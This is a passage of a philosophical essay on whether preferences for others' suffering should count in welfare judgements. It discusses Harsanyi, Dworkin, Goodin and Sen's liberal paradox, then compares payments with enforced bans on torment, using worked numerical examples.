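Supporters could instead ask the party to let them alter its memory so that it will believe the punishment is real. The party could accept if it wants the feeling of revenge, since it would have that feeling for the rest of its life, but it would refuse if it wants its enemies to suffer, because it would know before the alteration that they won't.

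## Ruling out preferences for others' suffering

Another reply to the objection is that supporters of relief should not have to compensate people who want the suffering to continue. If hostile preferences count for nothing, a torturer who loses his victim has no claim to compensation, and the victim has a right to relief whether or not anyone pays for it.

Most of the debate about preferences for others' suffering has been among writers on utilitarianism, because many utilitarians judge a policy by how well it satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. Suppose that ending one victim's torment is worth 1,000 to the victim and uses resources worth 10, while a thousand enemies who want the torment to continue would lose 3 each. The total is 1,000 − 10 − 3,000 = −2,010, so a utilitarian who counts all of these preferences has to let the torment continue.

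### Harsanyi on ill will

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi corrected preferences for mistakes by counting what people would want if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. Some hostile wishes might survive this correction, so he also excluded all preferences he called antisocial, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

His reason was that our moral duties to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards someone can't oblige us to help them hurt another person out of malice, no matter how many sadists would enjoy it. Hostile people remain members of the moral community, and their wishes for food or safety count as much as anyone's, but their hostile preferences don't count.

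The exact scope of this rule is unclear. The rule seems to cover Clara's wish to stay ahead of David, at least if she resents his gains, because the list includes envy. Whether it covers retribution is less clear, since someone who wants a murderer to suffer may sincerely deny malice and say that justice requires it. Harsanyi knew he lacked a precise criterion. The philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed a similar distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, and Harsanyi regretted that Nelson gave no clear way to tell them apart.

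### Dworkin on equal treatment

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought instead that only personal preferences should count, and not external ones. A personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short reference entry, summarises this distinction from his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*. Dworkin wanted to exclude external preferences partly to avoid double counting. If they counted too, Sarah's wishes would count once through her and again through everyone who wants her to have her way.

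Dworkin gave a fuller argument in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981). He imagines a society that counts everyone's preferences equally, but where many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If officials try to satisfy that wish too, Sarah gets much more than she otherwise would, and the result is as unequal as if the constitution had openly favoured her. A Nazi's wish that Jews should have less is the hostile counterpart to the wish that Sarah should have more.

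Dworkin argues that utilitarianism contradicts itself if it counts either wish. It appeals to people because it treats them as equals, so it implies that the Nazi's theory of who deserves what is false and that officials should oppose it. Officials cannot also have a duty to satisfy the Nazi's wish as energetically as any other. They can be neutral between a taste for poetry and a taste for push-pin, a children's game, because neither is a rival theory of justice.

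A utilitarian might answer that officials would count only the Nazi's disappointment as a loss and could still call his theory false. This reply has some force, but Dworkin calls it too quick. If there were enough disappointed Nazis, Jews would receive less because Nazis wanted them to, which equal counting was supposed to prevent.

As a remedy, Dworkin proposes a right that protects people from receiving less because others think they should have less on account of who they are, or because others care less for them than for other people. He describes this right as a trump over the general welfare, so it blocks a policy that violates it even if the policy would satisfy more preferences overall.

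The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that discarding the wishes of Sarah's admirers fails to treat the admirers as equals. Dworkin replied that preferences differ from votes. An admirer who gives Sarah his only vote has used it up, but if his wish for Sarah is ignored, all his wishes for his own life still count in full. Likewise, if a hostile party's wish for others to suffer is ignored, all its wishes for its own life still count in full.

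Dworkin's test does not require anyone to detect malice, so it also excludes a calm wish that the guilty should suffer. But it excludes the wish only as a preference for officials to satisfy. It does not refute the moral claim that justice requires a murderer's torment, which opponents still have to answer with an argument about punishment.

### Goodin on laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, thinks rights come too late. Suppose a legislature weighs the pleasure citizens would take in humiliating a minority, and a bill of rights then blocks the policy. The minority is safe, but the state has already disrespected it by giving weight to that pleasure. Goodin would rather officials filter out such preferences before adding up what citizens want.

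Goodin looks within people's own preferences for reasons to ignore the hostile ones. Someone who hates his neighbours may wish he didn't, and officials respect this deeper preference by ignoring his hatred. Goodin also adapts Hegel's argument that a master gets no real recognition from a slave he treats as a thing. Goodin argues that a sadist finds it more satisfying to kick a man than a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. The sadist's own desire therefore implies a preference for public policies that respect human dignity.

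The argument about sadism is ingenious but covers few cases. It fails if the sadist wants pain rather than humiliation, because a being without social standing can feel pain. Even a sadist who wants humiliation could be satisfied if the law respected everyone's dignity except his victim's.

Goodin also observes that people often launder their own preferences when they make decisions in public. Anthropologists found that Thai villagers voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because they came to care more about the good of the community during the discussion. He concedes that "principled malevolence" could survive this process, because a fanatic isn't embarrassed to tell a meeting that the wicked should suffer.

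### Is compassion excluded too?

A rule that discards all preferences about what happens to others would also discard compassion. Harsanyi's rule keeps compassion because, on his account, sympathy is the basis of morality. He later argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that altruistic desires are genuine and not a disguised search for pleasure. Parents who make sacrifices for their children, for instance, mainly want the children to be happy. Goodin's argument about the sadist does not exclude compassion either, since wanting to help someone whose dignity one recognises is not self-defeating.

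Dworkin excludes both kind and hostile wishes. To see the effect, suppose sympathetic bystanders in the opening example value the victim's relief at 200 in total.

| Preferences counted | Victim | Sympathisers | Enemies | Resources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 200 | −3,000 | −10 | −1,810 |
| All except hostile ones | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | −10 | 1,190 |
| Only personal ones | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 990 |

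Both rules support relieving the victim's pain, because the victim's wish to be free of it is a personal preference, which neither rule excludes. The rules can give different results when victims compete for help. Suppose a doctor can treat either Sarah or a stranger in equal pain. Counting the love of Sarah's admirers would put her first, but Dworkin's rule does not count that love, so she and the stranger would have equal claims.

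Dworkin thinks compassionate people are entitled to vote for welfare programmes or foreign aid that they believe justice requires. His example is the English liberals who campaigned in the 1960s to legalise homosexual relationships. They argued that the law was unjust, and their case would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed. Similarly, a victim's right to relief would not depend on how many people felt sorry for the victim, although the chances of getting that relief might.

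### Sen's liberal paradox

Excluding hostile preferences means giving up the idea that a good policy must always respect what everyone prefers. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed how that idea can conflict with even a small amount of personal liberty. He proved that no rule for making social choices can do all of the following:

- work for every possible set of individual preferences
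- rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it
- give at least two people the final say over one private matter each

His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a sexually explicit novel whose British publisher had faced an obscenity trial. A prudish man and a lewd man rank the possibilities as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
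| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than let it corrupt the lewd man. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort more.

If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, respecting liberty means letting the prude decide, and he would choose that nobody read it. If the choice is between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd man should decide, and he would choose to read it. Respecting liberty therefore means ranking the lewd man reading it first, nobody reading it second and the prude reading it third. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. So whatever society chooses, another option is better under one of the principles.

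The conflict disappears if we ignore each man's opinion about what the other reads. The prude would leave the book alone and the lewd man would read it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, connects Sen's paradox to this more general problem of objectionable preferences.

A similar conflict can arise over suffering. Suppose that two enemies would each lose 10 by being tormented, and each values the other's torment at 12. Each would refuse torment if he had the final say over his own treatment. Yet both prefer mutual torment to none, because each values it at −10 + 12 = 2. If they could sell their rights, they would sign a contract for mutual torment. A right to relief that nobody can sell would block the contract, but its defenders could not claim that this benefited either man by his own values.

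Two of Sen's critics, Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham, answered that liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of free choice when a person's choices affect others' welfare. In his reply, Sen (1971) called this liberalism an "empty box", because it would defend a person's freedom "only so long as nobody else objects". A right to relief with that exception would not protect anyone whose enemies objected.

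### Why exclusion needs enforcement

A person may still act on a preference that a moral theory excludes. In the earlier payment example, the most hostile opponent demanded 310 for relief, including 300 to compensate for its hostility cost. If that cost has no moral weight, supporters owe the opponent at most 10. But the opponent still controls the victims and will refuse anything below 310.

Goodin's proposals illustrate the difference between the two questions. He suggests that legislatures should forbid racist arguments in debate, as some already forbid insults to their members. He admits that legislators could still vote for racist laws for racist reasons, and he defends the rule mainly because it protects people's self-respect. He also points out that a majority can amend a constitution, so even legal rights ultimately depend on the majority's acceptance.

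A ban that someone has to enforce should apply to acts rather than motives. A torturer can always say that he wants to deter crime, and may half believe it. Dworkin faced a similar difficulty with people who want to restrict pornography, because their tastes and moral disapproval cannot be separated. He suggested that the law should not seriously damage anyone to satisfy such mixed motives. Agony is serious damage, and a ban on inflicting it would not require proof of hatred. It would also protect people whom a government tortures for purely practical reasons.

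A party might obey such a ban in a way its supporters didn't intend. A regime forbidden to torment its prisoners might kill them instead, just as Jackson, Mississippi, closed its swimming pools when it could no longer segregate them.

### Agreeing on a ban in advance

Parties might willingly enforce a ban on torment if they agreed to it before knowing who the victims would be. Suppose again that torment is as bad for the victim as losing 1,000 and is worth 3 to an enemy. A party with a 50 percent chance of having an enemy at its mercy would gain 1.5 on average from being allowed to torment, so it would do better under a ban if its own chance of being tormented were more than 0.15 percent.

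This kind of agreement resembles what Goodin calls reciprocal forbearance, in which each person gives up meddling on condition that others do the same. He notes that it offers little to "persistent minorities", whose forbearance the majority will never need. It would offer even less to animals, since no negotiator expects to become one. A party sure of winning would also have no selfish reason to sign. Someone who thought he would deserve torment if guilty might refuse even at high risk to himself.

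Uncertainty about who will suffer is not enough to protect victims if each has many enemies. Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from the choices of someone with an equal chance of being anybody in society. In the opening example, that person would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the victim and a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of being an enemy. If hostile pleasures counted, the chance of gaining 3 would outweigh the chance of losing 1,000. So Harsanyi had to exclude antisocial preferences as well as assume equal chances.

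Experiments by Beckman and colleagues, who used a statistical model to estimate the influence of envy and malice, suggest that people object less to others' gains when they are behind a "veil of ignorance", meaning they do not know their own position. Opposition to gains that harmed nobody was as high as 60 percent in some cases when people knew their position, but only 10 percent overall behind the veil. The veil's typical effect was probably smaller than the difference between these figures, because the first comes from the worst cases and the second is an average.

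People could become more supportive behind a veil without becoming any less envious. Suppose a proposal would give $10 to one of five people, chosen by position. Once the positions are known, the four who get nothing have a reason to object if they are even slightly envious. Beforehand, each has a one-in-five chance of getting the money, which is worth $2 on average. If they resent each dollar that goes to someone else as much as losing 10 cents, the four-in-five chance that someone else gets the $10 is as bad as losing 80 cents on average. They should therefore support the proposal, and would oppose it only if a dollar for someone else bothered them as much as losing more than 25 cents.

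Real parties usually know much about their position. A state knows how strong its army is and who its enemies are. In *Pareto Damaging Behaviors*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) studied people who knew exactly which payoff was theirs. Participants chose how much money they and another person would receive. They often chose options that reduced one person's payment without increasing the other's, even when they had nothing to retaliate for.

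Negotiators would therefore do best to seek a ban early, while the future distribution of power is still uncertain. They would also need to set up enforcement early, because whoever gained the most power would have less reason to keep the promise. Even then, requiring unanimity could prevent a ban. If each of 20 parties independently had a 10 percent chance of objecting, there would be only about a 12 percent chance that all would agree.

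### Bans compared with payments

Unlike payments, a ban gives nobody a reason to become cruel or pretend to be. In the payment example, supporters valued relief at 200 and could buy it from a moderately hostile opponent for 60. Suppose this payment led three other parties to create victims and demand 60 each for sparing them. Supporters would then pay 240 in total, and would have been better off if they could have committed to never paying.

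Payments are easier to enforce when they can be made in instalments, because the recipient loses money by breaking the deal. A ban requires inspectors and someone strong enough to punish violations. Most parties may give up little by complying because they never wanted to torment anyone, so the resources needed to enforce the ban depend mainly on how strong the few objectors are.

If an objector resists, enforcing the ban could mean a war. Suppose that supporters value freeing the victims at 200 and have a 75 percent chance of doing so by force, but would lose 120 in the war, while the opponent would lose 40. Their expected gain is 0.75 × 200 − 120 = 30. Paying the moderately hostile opponent 60 would leave them 140 ahead, which is much better if it doesn't encourage others. If their chance of success were only 50 percent, fighting would lose them 20 on average. These figures leave out the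 people who would suffer in the war, and the opponent might treat its victims even worse once fighting started.

The threat of enforcement can make a payment possible where none was before. The most hostile opponent would lose 310 if it gave up its victims, so supporters could not buy relief from it for 200 or less. But if the alternative is the war with 75 percent odds, the opponent expects to lose 0.75 × 310 + 40 = 272.5 by fighting, so it would do better to give up its victims for any payment above 37.5. Supporters would pay up to 170, since they expect to gain only 30 from fighting.

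Supporters who believe that relief is a right may find even this payment shameful, because the opponent would still profit from its victims. But refusing to pay would leave the victims facing a 25 percent chance of continued torment and the dangers of a war. The opponent never agreed to the ban and may regard enforcement as conquest. Other powers that don't want to torture anyone might share that view and refuse to help, fearing that a coalition strong enough to enforce this ban could later impose others on them.
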